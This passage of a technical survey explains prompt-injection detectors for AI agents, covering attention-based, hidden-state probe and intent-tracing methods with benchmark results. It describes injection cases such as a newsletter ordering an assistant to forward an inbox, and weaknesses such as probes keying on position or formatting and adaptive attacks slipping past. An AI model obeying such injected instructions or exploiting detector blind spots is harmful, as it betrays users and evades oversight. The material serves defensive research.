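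Kawasaki and Lee also tested a classifier that reads the last layer's hidden state instead of attention. It scored 0.87 to 0.99 with matching training data but averaged 0.58 across datasets. This may be because hidden states contain much more detail about the particular text, such as its keywords, which a classifier can learn instead of the attack. They used a simple classifier on a single layer, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer from other hidden-state probes.

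### What happens when the classifier models more

AttnDA assumes the attention heads vary independently, but they don't. To test whether a more realistic model would help, Kawasaki and Lee changed the covariance matrix, which describes how the heads vary together. They trained four versions on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows the AUROC on each test set.

| What the classifier models | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
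|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships between all heads | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Relationships within each layer | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Each head's variance only (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Differences in means only | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The two more complex versions did better on AgentDojo but mostly failed elsewhere. With 336 heads, the full covariance matrix has 112,896 entries, and the classifier has to estimate them from a few dozen examples at most, so it can easily learn coincidences. Ignoring the variances didn't work well either, because noisy heads then count too much.

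Across the five models, the more complex version with all relationships had the best results when the training and test data came from the same dataset, so an operator who knows exactly what inputs to expect might still prefer it. For an agent that keeps getting new tools, though, AttnDA's more stable results probably matter more than a few extra points on familiar data.

### How much 51 samples can show

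The AgentDojo results are based on just 51 samples, 25 from the banking tasks and 26 from the tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Kawasaki and Lee ran out of GPU memory for the rest of AgentDojo. They also had to split the 51 samples between training and testing, so a few unusual cases could change the results considerably.

The figures are unstable. With Gemma-2-9B, Attention Tracker scored 0.83 on AgentDojo when it selected attention heads using artificial sentences, but only 0.53 when it used examples from AgentDojo itself. More relevant training data should not normally make a detector so much worse.

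The choice of test samples alone can't explain AttnDA's advantage on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled the test set and got a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's average of 0.94, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the small training set. The evidence that AttnDA transfers better to other datasets is weaker, because when both detectors were trained on AgentDojo, Attention Tracker's averages on the other three datasets all fell within AttnDA's intervals.

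The other agent datasets have limits too. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless samples, so one false alarm would change the false positive rate by more than six percentage points, even if all 16 were used for testing. LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the injections from 272 emails to create harmless versions. The pairs are well matched, but the harmless emails are not a realistic sample of what an assistant would receive. Kawasaki and Lee also didn't test AttnDA on any newer models.

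### Separate heads for presence and success

Several detectors from 2026 use more of the attention pattern than Attention Tracker does. The most similar to it is BASIS, which Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built from the same ratio of attention to the task and the data. One linear probe estimates whether the input contains an injection, and another estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the input only if both scores are above their thresholds.

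To train the second probe, Qin and colleagues ran the model on attacked inputs and recorded which attacks succeeded. Once trained, both probes need only the attention weights from prefill. The two questions depended on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the first probe typically used about 10 heads per task, while the second used 100 to 300.

Across six models and four language tasks, the second probe separated successful from failed attacks with an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the score that measures whether an injection is present. In one test on sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks without any detector. Attention Tracker still blocked all 322, whereas BASIS blocked 12.4% of them. BASIS also let through some successful attacks, equal to 1.6% of all 500. In the hardest adaptive test, which used a different prompt template, adaptive attacks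 raised that share from 0.6% to 24.0%.

On detection alone, Attention Tracker and BASIS both reached an average AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, including Qwen3-32B. This suggests that Attention Tracker's problem on AgentDojo is not that newer or larger models lack the distraction effect. The four tasks were sentiment classification, translation, summarization and reading comprehension, each with a clear instruction and separate data. On Gupta and Tembey's more varied attacks, Attention Tracker's overall AUROC was only 0.707 with their Gemma model.

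Qin and colleagues also compared six ways of turning attention into a score, including the raw attention to the task and the ratio, and got almost identical results on the one model and task they tested. The formula therefore seems to matter less than which heads a detector reads and what data it learns from. BASIS has not been tested on long tool results, where those choices hurt Attention Tracker most.

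### Attention as a graph

*Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, treats tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as links. It measures how well connected the network is, rather than how much attention goes to the task. The idea is that a successful injection splits the network, because the model can't follow the attacker and keep a normal pattern of attention at the same time.

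The measure is called algebraic connectivity. An earlier paper with a similar name, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), describes how to build such a graph. First, it makes the links symmetric, so that the attention from one token to another becomes a single link between them. It then combines the heads in each layer into one weighted graph with links $W$. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix that contains each token's total link strength, the graph's Laplacian is

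$$L = D - W$$

The algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and small if only weak links connect the pieces. For example, a graph might have two tokens from the instructions and two from the user's message. If the link within each pair has strength 1 and every link between the pairs has strength 0.1, the algebraic connectivity is 0.4. If all the links have strength 1, it is 4.

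*Spectral Guardrails* proves that a successful injection must make the algebraic connectivity collapse. Its detector combines several measures from each layer and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It also beat the text classifier DeBERTa-v3 on two of three benchmarks.

On the benchmark where wording was the weakest clue to an attack, the detector scored 0.965 and TF-IDF, a method based on word counts, scored 0.951. Word counts almost solve this test, so the graph adds little. It could be more useful against attacks paraphrased to avoid typical words, and that possibility is the main argument for looking inside the model.

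The attacks in these tests were in the user's message and tried to override the system's instructions, so the results provide little evidence about injections in tool results. The earlier paper studies agents, but it detects hallucinated tool calls, which are mistakes the model makes without any attacker. Despite the similar title, its results are not evidence about prompt injection.

### Finding the text behind a tool call

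AttnLocate, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *What Guides the Agent?*, was designed for agents. After the model writes a tool call, AttnLocate searches for the piece of outside text that led to it. In the inbox example, this search happens after the agent has written the command to forward the inbox but before the application carries it out.

AttnLocate first collects the attention from the tool call's tokens to every token of the outside text. It averages the heads in each layer and gives the most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up the model. A small neural network then searches the result for a continuous stretch of text that guided the call. If it finds one, AttnLocate checks where the text came from and whether that source has the authority to request the action. A stranger's newsletter would not have the authority to request that an inbox be forwarded, so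 the application would block the call.

This solves part of the problem with long tool results, because an instruction only has to stand out from the text around it, not change the average attention over the whole input. However, some tokens, known as attention sinks, attract a lot of attention without influencing the answer. When Gao and colleagues trained the detector to discount these tokens, its false positive rate in one test fell from 41.7% to 5.6%, while its true positive rate fell only from 94.6% to 92.7%.

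Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on InjecAgent and on MCPTox, which puts its attacks in tool descriptions. AttnLocate reached an average AUROC of 0.956, with a true positive rate of 93.4% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with AttnDA's, because only successful attacks count as positives for AttnLocate. On three model setups, AttnLocate did better than two other methods that trace a tool call back to its source. TracLLM, which caught more attacks than the other of these two, caught 87% to 90% at false positive rates of 13% to 17%.

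AttnLocate still misses more attacks in long inputs. It caught 97.2% of attacks in contexts of up to 256 tokens but only 85.7% in those above 2,048, while its false positive rate fell from 7.1% to 1.6%. It becomes less likely to raise any alarm as inputs grow, whereas Attention Tracker can drift towards a false alarm on a long clean document.

The main results also come from favourable conditions, because Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. When they moved a detector trained on one setup of Qwen3-8B to five other setups without retraining, AUROC ranged from 0.859 to 0.921, which is encouraging for an operator who wants to change models. But all these tests used MCPTox, so they don't show whether the detector would work on an unfamiliar kind of tool data, where AttnDA lost most of its accuracy.

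## Probes that read hidden states

Some detectors use the model's hidden states instead of its attention weights. A probe estimates from a hidden state whether the input contains an injection. The model computes its hidden states during prefill anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, as Kale and Vishwanath note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

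### How to build a linear probe

The builder of a probe first chooses which token and layer to read the hidden state from. The token is usually the last one in the input. The best layer differs between models, so builders often train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples.

The builder next runs the model on inputs with and without an injection and saves the hidden state $h$ from each run. Each hidden state gets a label $y$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. Many builders also rescale each number in the hidden state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training examples.

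A linear probe has one weight for every number in the hidden state, plus a constant $b$. It computes a score

$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

by multiplying each number by its weight, adding up the results and adding $b$. The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

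The loss is small if $p$ is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless inputs. It becomes very large if the probe is confident and wrong. Training updates the probe's weights but not the language model's.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the probe has two training examples, an attack at (2, 1) and a harmless email at (1, 2). With all weights at zero, the probe gives both a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Each example contributes $(p-y)h$ to the slope of the loss, which is (−1, −0.5) for the attack and (0.5, 1) for the harmless email. The average is (−0.25, 0.25).

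Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a step size of 4, far larger than in practice, the weights become (1, −1). The constant stays at 0 because the two examples' effects on it cancel. The attack now scores 1, with a probability of 0.73, the harmless email scores −1, with a probability of 0.27, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

A new email at (1.8, 1.5) gets a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57, so the probe would flag it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

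This procedure doesn't determine what the two numbers represent. The first might rise when a text gives the model an order, or it might just rise with the text's length, which would separate attacks from harmless emails equally well if the attacks in the training data happen to be longer.

### TaskTracker and the change in hidden states

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) present in *Get my drift?*, measures how outside data changes the model's hidden state. It first runs the model on the user task alone, and then on the task together with the retrieved text. Each time, it takes the hidden state of the last token and subtracts the first from the second:

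$$\Delta h = h_{\text{task and data}} - h_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose the user task alone gives a hidden state of (1.0, 0.4). Adding a clean email might change this to (1.1, 0.5), a difference of (0.1, 0.1), while adding one that contains an injection might change it to (1.9, 0.2), a difference of (0.9, −0.2). The probe gets only the difference. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, which helps a single probe work across many tasks.

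In both runs, a template prompts the model to start listing the requests it is about to carry out. This is meant to make the model's current instructions clearer in the hidden state, but Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the template may not be necessary.

The probe's training data consisted of paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without an ordinary task inserted, such as a trivia question. The test set had longer documents, coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), none of which were in the training data. At the best of the layers tested, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

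One test checked whether the probe was only detecting the presence of a question. Attacked and clean paragraphs contained the same question, but the attacked ones included an instruction to answer it, while the clean ones mentioned it in passing ("you may be wondering..."). On the smallest model, the probe's AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The probe could therefore tell the two kinds of paragraph apart at the deeper layer, but it could have done so by detecting the phrase that began every attack in this test.

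TaskTracker did worse on a private set of about 13,000 examples that included very long documents, code and tool use. It scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier trained on similar data. After retraining on similar data, TaskTracker scored 0.989.

The original study also compared injected tasks that the model carried out with ones it ignored. A second version of the detector, which uses a small neural network to measure the distance between the two hidden states, gave similar values for both. TaskTracker therefore seems to detect that the model has registered another instruction, but offers little help in predicting whether the model will follow it.

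### PIShield and its rivals

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the model only the outside text, without the user's task, in place of a user's message, and take the hidden state of the final token at one layer. They reason that models trained to follow instructions must represent whether a text contains an instruction. This approach could also help with injections that stay close to the user's task, such as an order to give a wrong answer to the user's own question, which may not look like a change of task.

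The training data consists of 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 attacked texts, which contain an instruction. The clean texts come from Wikipedia and the input fields of Alpaca, a collection of instructions and example inputs. The team made most of the attacked texts by inserting an Alpaca instruction into a clean text. The main version uses layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a layer the team chose using a fifth of the training data.

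Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors on six clean datasets and eight sets of attacks. The table lists the average error rates and time per input.

| Detector | FPR | FNR | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 |
| Attention Tracker | 32.8% | 55.3% | 0.038 |
| TaskTracker | 27.4% | 31.7% | 0.519 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 10.4% | 0.753 |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.044 |
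| Prompt-Guard | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 |
| Protect AI detector | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.012 |
| InjecGuard | 8.2% | 66.3% | 0.014 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 |

DataSentinel uses a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, and PromptArmor simply prompts a language model to check whether the text contains an injection. The last four are small text classifiers.

The averages combine very different results for short and long texts. Attention Tracker flagged none of the clean inputs in the four short datasets, but 98% and 99% of those in the two long ones, which contain texts of up to 10,000 words. TaskTracker flagged 71% and 86% of the long clean texts, and DataSentinel flagged all of them. Attention Tracker also detected every attack in the long texts, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize attacks, because it flagged almost all the long clean texts too.

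The comparison favours PIShield in some ways. Its training data included texts of up to 10,000 words, the same maximum as the long test sets. Attention Tracker ran on Qwen2-1.5B, and PromptArmor used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But Zou and colleagues also tried other thresholds for Attention Tracker, TaskTracker and Prompt-Guard on the four short datasets, and found none that kept both kinds of error low on all four.

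PIShield missed at most 2% of adaptive attacks in one test. Harmless instructions may be a more immediate problem. None of the clean training texts contained any, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag them. The clean test sets consist largely of passages and answer options, so a low false positive rate there doesn't show how often the probe would flag ordinary emails that ask someone to reply by Friday.

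### Detecting exposure in an agent

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of probe to agents that take several steps. Before each action, the probe estimates whether the latest tool result contains an injection, a condition the team calls exposure. The label is 1 if the result contains an injection, even if the agent then ignores it, and 0 otherwise.

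The probe reads the hidden state at the markers that open the agent's reply, before the agent has written anything. The signal is strongest around that point. On Qwen3-8B, probes at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.976 there, 0.935 after the agent had finished reasoning, and 0.794 after it had written its tool call.

Dong and colleagues trained probes on 8 combinations of AgentDojo application, system prompt and attack wording, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each model's best layer using the same test set. But a Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965 on examples from InjecAgent and AgentDyn, another test environment for agents.

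A probe for one model can also monitor another. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on conversations that other models had produced, and its probe did about as well as each model's own. A company could therefore monitor a closed model by running a small open one alongside it. This works for detecting exposure because whether the text contains an injection doesn't depend on which model will act on it.

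When trained to predict an attack's eventual success instead of exposure, the Qwen3-8B probe performed worse, and its AUROC on the different test sets fell to between 0.825 and 0.891. This may be partly because success also depends on what the agent does several steps later.

An injection can succeed even when the model puts the risk into words. In this study's audit, Qwen3-8B recognised the risk but failed to defend against it in 47.0% of turns. The audit covered only turns that the probe had flagged correctly, in especially difficult banking and travel scenarios. GPT-5.4 judged each turn from the reasoning and the action alone.

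In another 22.1% of turns, the model both recognised the danger and acted safely. The final attack failed in 92.9% of the cases with such a turn, but fewer than half of the cases in which the attack failed had one. Because many attacks fail without any visible defence, the 47.0% is not an attack success rate.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to narrow this gap. If the probe's probability is above 0.5, the system starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder that it has just read untrusted content and must stick to the user's task. In the hardest scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

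In runs without attacks, Qwen3-8B completed 54.3% of its tasks when the reminder was added at every step. It completed 69.1% when the probe decided when to add the reminder, slightly more than the 65.6% it completed without any defence. A false alarm does little harm in this design, because the agent gets a reminder and can carry on.

### Position, length and formatting

The harmless examples in the exposure probe's training data are other steps from runs set up for an attack, often from before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. This is a weakness because attacks and harmless examples then differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether there is an injection.

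To test how much this matters, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the conversation, such as the step number, the number of messages and the length of the latest tool output. It had no access to the text or the hidden states. On the standard AgentDojo test, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the hidden-state probes' 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier given only the four numbers that describe position reached 0.80 to 0.86.

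Testing on new applications doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same clues are present there too. Dong and colleagues report that the gap between training and test results shrinks with more training data, and take this as a sign that the probe relies less on shortcuts. But a shortcut that works equally well in both sets leaves no gap, so a shrinking gap doesn't establish that.

To find out what the probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath changed only the injected text and kept the rest of the conversation as similar as possible. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The file with the bill contains a formatted message, supposedly from the user, that orders another payment. The team compared this attack with four variants:

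- The clean twin is the same moment in a run without the injection.
- The harmless look-alike has the same formatted message, but the text only says that a planning meeting has moved.
- The harmless instruction is a sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the order to make a payment but drops the formatting around it.

The table shows the median share of each variant that the probes flagged, over six open-weight models and at a threshold of 0.5. The standard probes follow Dong and colleagues' method, and the others were also trained on matched negatives, which are harmless examples made to resemble the attacks.

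| Variant | Correct result | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | pass | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | pass | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | pass | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | flag | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes learned something about injections, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But most of their alarms on clean twins were for text with nothing suspicious in it.

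Position may also help explain why two of the studies reached different results. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, and concluded that detection depends on this training. Dong and colleagues reached 0.964 with a version of Qwen3-8B that also lacked it. A base model can represent how far a conversation has progressed without representing that an instruction is out of place, so Dong and colleagues' result may partly reflect position. However, the studies used different models and data, and neither tested this explanation.

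### What matched negatives change

The fix uses the same kind of probe but adds training examples. For each attack with the formatted message, Kale and Vishwanath added a clean twin and a harmless look-alike as negative examples, and a plain-text version as another attack. They also added all the other steps from the clean runs. They added only about 450 to 580 look-alikes per model, compared with more than 12,000 harmless examples already in the training data.

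Each addition reduced a different kind of false alarm. In familiar applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on other clean twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on other look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but many clean twins still triggered an alarm.

When a monitor raises a false alarm, the main consequence is a second check by a slower system, such as another language model. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many second checks a million tool outputs would need if 1% of them contained an attack. At a threshold of 0.5 in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, and the matched probe would send 74,000. At one second each, the checks would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the matched probe.

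A stricter threshold hides most of this difference. When the team set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in its training applications, both probes needed about 20,000 checks. But the matched probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one.

Most of that improvement came from a change in how the team fitted the classifier, which caught 91% even without the matched negatives. Adding the matched negatives mainly reduced false alarms on unusual content. At this threshold, the matched probe flagged 2% of look-alikes, compared with 22% for the standard probe.

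Training a probe on matched negatives can also make it miss more attacks in new applications. With a threshold based on the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks, while the matched probe caught 74%. An operator who has such traffic, and finds few look-alikes in it, might reasonably prefer the standard probe.

It is also unclear how much the hidden states add. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the same matched data, separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. It was worse at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold transferred poorly to new applications, where it caught 38% of successful attacks while the probe caught 82%. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account within each application, so both classifiers may have learned to recognise an account number or email address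 in familiar applications.

### A banner full of gibberish

Kale and Vishwanath built on a smaller study of an agent that works from screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) placed malicious banners on webpages from Mind2Web and trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe separated pages with a banner from clean pages at an AUROC of 0.998.

The team then replaced the malicious text with other content without changing the banner's position, size or colours. The same probe scored 0.489 at telling malicious banners from banners with scrambled letters, no better than guessing. It scored 0.718 against banners with a harmless instruction and 0.990 against plain coloured rectangles. The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it, although the 0.718 score is consistent with some sensitivity to what the text means.

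For injections in the page's underlying text or in tool results, a baseline using four numbers about the conversation scored an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. But one of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is always zero for clean examples. A real monitor has no clean version to compare with, so the baseline couldn't serve as a detector, and its score reflects a flaw in the test.

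The study covers only one model and 20 test runs, and the harmless instructions came from five templates. The 95% interval for scrambled banners is 0.327 to 0.647, which doesn't rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

### Leaving out whole datasets

A probe can also learn which dataset an example comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Six contained only malicious examples and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label examples from these datasets correctly just by recognising each dataset's style. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time.

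A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, which puts examples from every dataset in both training and testing. When Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the overall AUROC fell to 0.912. The gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a large number of features that are easier to interpret. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

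$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight drops from 0.8 to 0.1 without a collection of company emails, its retention is at most 0.125, which means its apparent value depended largely on those emails. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the top features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap.

Some of the gap is probably due to unfamiliar attacks rather than the lost shortcut, since leaving out a dataset can also remove most examples of one kind of attack. The probes still detected indirect injections and attacks on agents better than Prompt Guard 2, LlamaGuard and a Llama model acting as a judge did at the same false positive rate on harmless prompts.

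Some later work uses the stricter test. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for example, leaves out each of its 13 datasets in turn and trains a separate probe each time.

### Controls for a credible result

A high AUROC on a random split is no longer good evidence that a probe detects injections. A convincing study now needs several controls:

- A baseline should use only position and length, and another should use only the words. If either matches the probe, the test gives no reason to think that the hidden states matter.
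- Each attack needs a clean twin, a harmless look-alike and an ordinary instruction in the same place, with a separate FPR for each. An average over normal traffic can hide a probe that flags nearly every look-alike.
- The test should include whole datasets and applications that are absent from training. This can't replace the matched cases, because a shortcut common to all the datasets would survive.
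- The choice of layer and threshold must not depend on the test examples. Kale and Vishwanath's rule for choosing a layer met this condition, but in new applications it cost up to 0.08 in AUROC compared with the best layer.
- Error margins should treat related steps and tasks as groups, because steps from the same run are not independent. When Kale and Vishwanath resampled whole tasks, the matched probe's 92% detection of successful attacks on Gemma-4-31B had a 95% interval of 59 to 100%.

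## How IntentGuard lists and traces the instructions a model means to follow

IntentGuard makes a model write down the instructions it is about to follow, then checks where each one came from. If an instruction came from an email, a webpage or another untrusted source, IntentGuard alerts the user or hides that text from the model. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and two US universities, present the method in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*.

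### Intent instead of appearance

Many detectors assume that external content shouldn't contain instructions. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, for example, Wen, Wang and colleagues argue that indirect attacks depend on instructions in that content, and they look for the changes these instructions cause inside the model.

Kang and colleagues think a defence should look for a model's plan to follow an instruction from untrusted data, rather than for the presence of an instruction. A model that follows instructions must somehow select which parts of its input to act on, and an injected instruction does harm only if the model acts on it. They conclude that a plan to follow an untrusted instruction is a strong sign of an attack, and that an instruction the model ignores needs no defence.

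Their example is an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework. Suppose a student asks an assistant to summarize it. A detector that looks for instructions may raise an alarm because the email is full of them. But the assistant only writes a summary, so the professor's instructions never become part of its plan. If the email also contained an order to forward the student's inbox, and the assistant was about to obey it, that order would be part of the plan.

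"Intent" here means the instructions in the input that the model is about to act on. Kang and colleagues define an instruction-following intent analyzer as any method that takes a model and its input and returns a list of those instructions, each matching a stretch of the input. IntentGuard can work with any such analyzer.

The IntentGuard paper also argues that a perfect analyzer always exists, because the model's own internal process is one. But the model may not settle on a list of instructions before it acts, and it may not be able to write down everything that influences its next step. The definition also leaves out attacks that contain no instruction, such as a false account number on an invoice.

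To identify an attack, IntentGuard needs a label showing who wrote each part of the input, because the list of intended instructions should also include the user's own request. In the simplest setup, the developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, and everything that tools return is untrusted. Any instruction from an untrusted part counts as malicious, regardless of its content.

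### From an email to two lists

In the inbox example, the last paragraph of a newsletter contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the inbox. After the application fetches the newsletter, the model reasons about what to do next, and IntentGuard steers that reasoning in three places.

The model's input includes a demonstration, a worked example of reasoning in the format IntentGuard needs. In the example, a user wants to arrange a lunch, and a tool result asks the assistant to send an unrelated email. The reasoning begins by listing only the lunch. The assistant then decides to send the email as well, and adds this to a second list at the end. The example shows the model that it should report any instruction it picks up while reasoning.

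IntentGuard then writes the start of the model's reasoning, which is a sentence saying that the model will first repeat the instructions it needs to follow, and the beginning of a numbered list. Because language models continue text consistently, the model usually completes the list. For the email, it might write only "summarize the new message".

The model now reasons as usual. When it produces the marker that ends its reasoning, IntentGuard replaces the marker with a sentence that introduces an updated list of instructions. If the model is going to follow the last paragraph, this list should contain both the request for a summary and the order to forward the inbox.

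IntentGuard extracts the two lists with a simple text search and combines them by default. An instruction therefore counts if it appears in either list, even if the model dropped it later.

IntentGuard does all this in a single run of the model, before the model calls a tool. Kang and colleagues expect the list to be more accurate than the answer to a separate question, because the same model produces both the list and the action from the same context. A detector that asks a model whether an email looks dangerous gives it a different task, and models often flag an injection when asked about it but follow it during ordinary work.

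IntentGuard also doesn't tell the model to resist. The model can plan to forward the inbox, as long as it puts this on the list. It doesn't have to recognise that the instruction is dangerous, which matters because in Dong and colleagues' audit, the model often didn't discuss the risk at all.

The method needs control over the model's reasoning text, but not access to its attention weights or hidden states. Operators who run open-weight models have that control, but customers of closed models usually can't edit the reasoning while the model is writing it, and often can't read all of it.

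### Tracing an instruction to its source

IntentGuard compares each instruction the model repeats with overlapping stretches of the input, called windows. Each window is half as long as the instruction and starts an eighth of the instruction's length after the previous one. IntentGuard doesn't search for an exact copy because the model may change capitalization or formatting when it repeats an instruction.

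For example, if the order to forward the inbox is 16 words long, the windows are 8 words long and start 2 words apart. IntentGuard gives each window a similarity score between 0 and 1 using the token set ratio, which measures the overlap between the unique words in the window and the instruction, ignoring word order. In common software libraries, the score is 1 if every word in the shorter text also appears in the longer one, so a window half as long as the instruction can still match it fully.

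IntentGuard joins the windows that reach the threshold of 0.7 and treats the joined text as the instruction's origin. The request to summarize the message matches windows in the user's prompt, so IntentGuard takes no action. The order to forward the inbox matches windows in the last paragraph of the untrusted email.

In alert mode, the application then asks the user to confirm before it does anything. In recovery mode, IntentGuard masks the matching text and runs the model again. The model now receives the newsletter without its last paragraph and can write the summary.

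Word overlap could also produce a false match. If an email quotes the user's request, as replies often do, the request may match text in both the trusted and untrusted parts of the input. A safe rule would need to handle such ties, because by default any overlap with untrusted text triggers an alert or a mask.

### Results on AgentDojo and Mind2Web

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, two open-weight reasoning models from 2025. They used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked test cases, and 440 Mind2Web tasks with injections added to the webpages. Their results are for recovery mode.

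The four classes of attack were fixed templates, beam search, GCG and PAIR. The team assumed that the attacker knows the defence and the model's weights, and adapted the attacks to each defence. PAIR was the strongest. The table shows PAIR's attack success rate (ASR) with no defence, with IntentGuard, and with PromptArmor, which also removes the injections it finds.

| Test and model | No defence | PromptArmor | IntentGuard |
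|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 67.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 72.6% | 66.1% | 10.9% |

The other three attack classes succeeded in 46 to 64% of cases without a defence, 25 to 32% with PromptArmor and 4 to 6% with IntentGuard. A prompt telling the model which part of its input to execute and which part only to process barely helped against most attacks.

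Kang and colleagues say the reduction under strong adaptive attacks is more than 90%. Under PAIR, that is true only for Qwen3-32B on Mind2Web. In the other three cases the reduction is between 85 and 87%, still far above PromptArmor's 8 to 9%. However, PromptArmor had to use the same model as the agent, and a stronger model might detect more.

IntentGuard also helped the agents finish the user's task during an attack. On AgentDojo under PAIR, Qwen3-32B completed 68.7% of user tasks with IntentGuard, compared with 46.4% without a defence and 43.2% with PromptArmor. On Mind2Web, it completed none without a defence and 69.5% with IntentGuard. IntentGuard masks only the injected text, so the agent can still read the rest of the webpage or email and usually continue the task.

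IntentGuard raised no false alarms in the tests without attacks. The next table shows the share of tasks each model completed in those tests.

| Test and model | No defence | IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 74.0% | 74.5% |

The only drop, from 84.0% to 81.0% (about 13 of 440 tasks), can't be due to wrongly masked text, because there were no false alarms. The extra text in the model's reasoning may have interfered with its work, or the difference may be chance.

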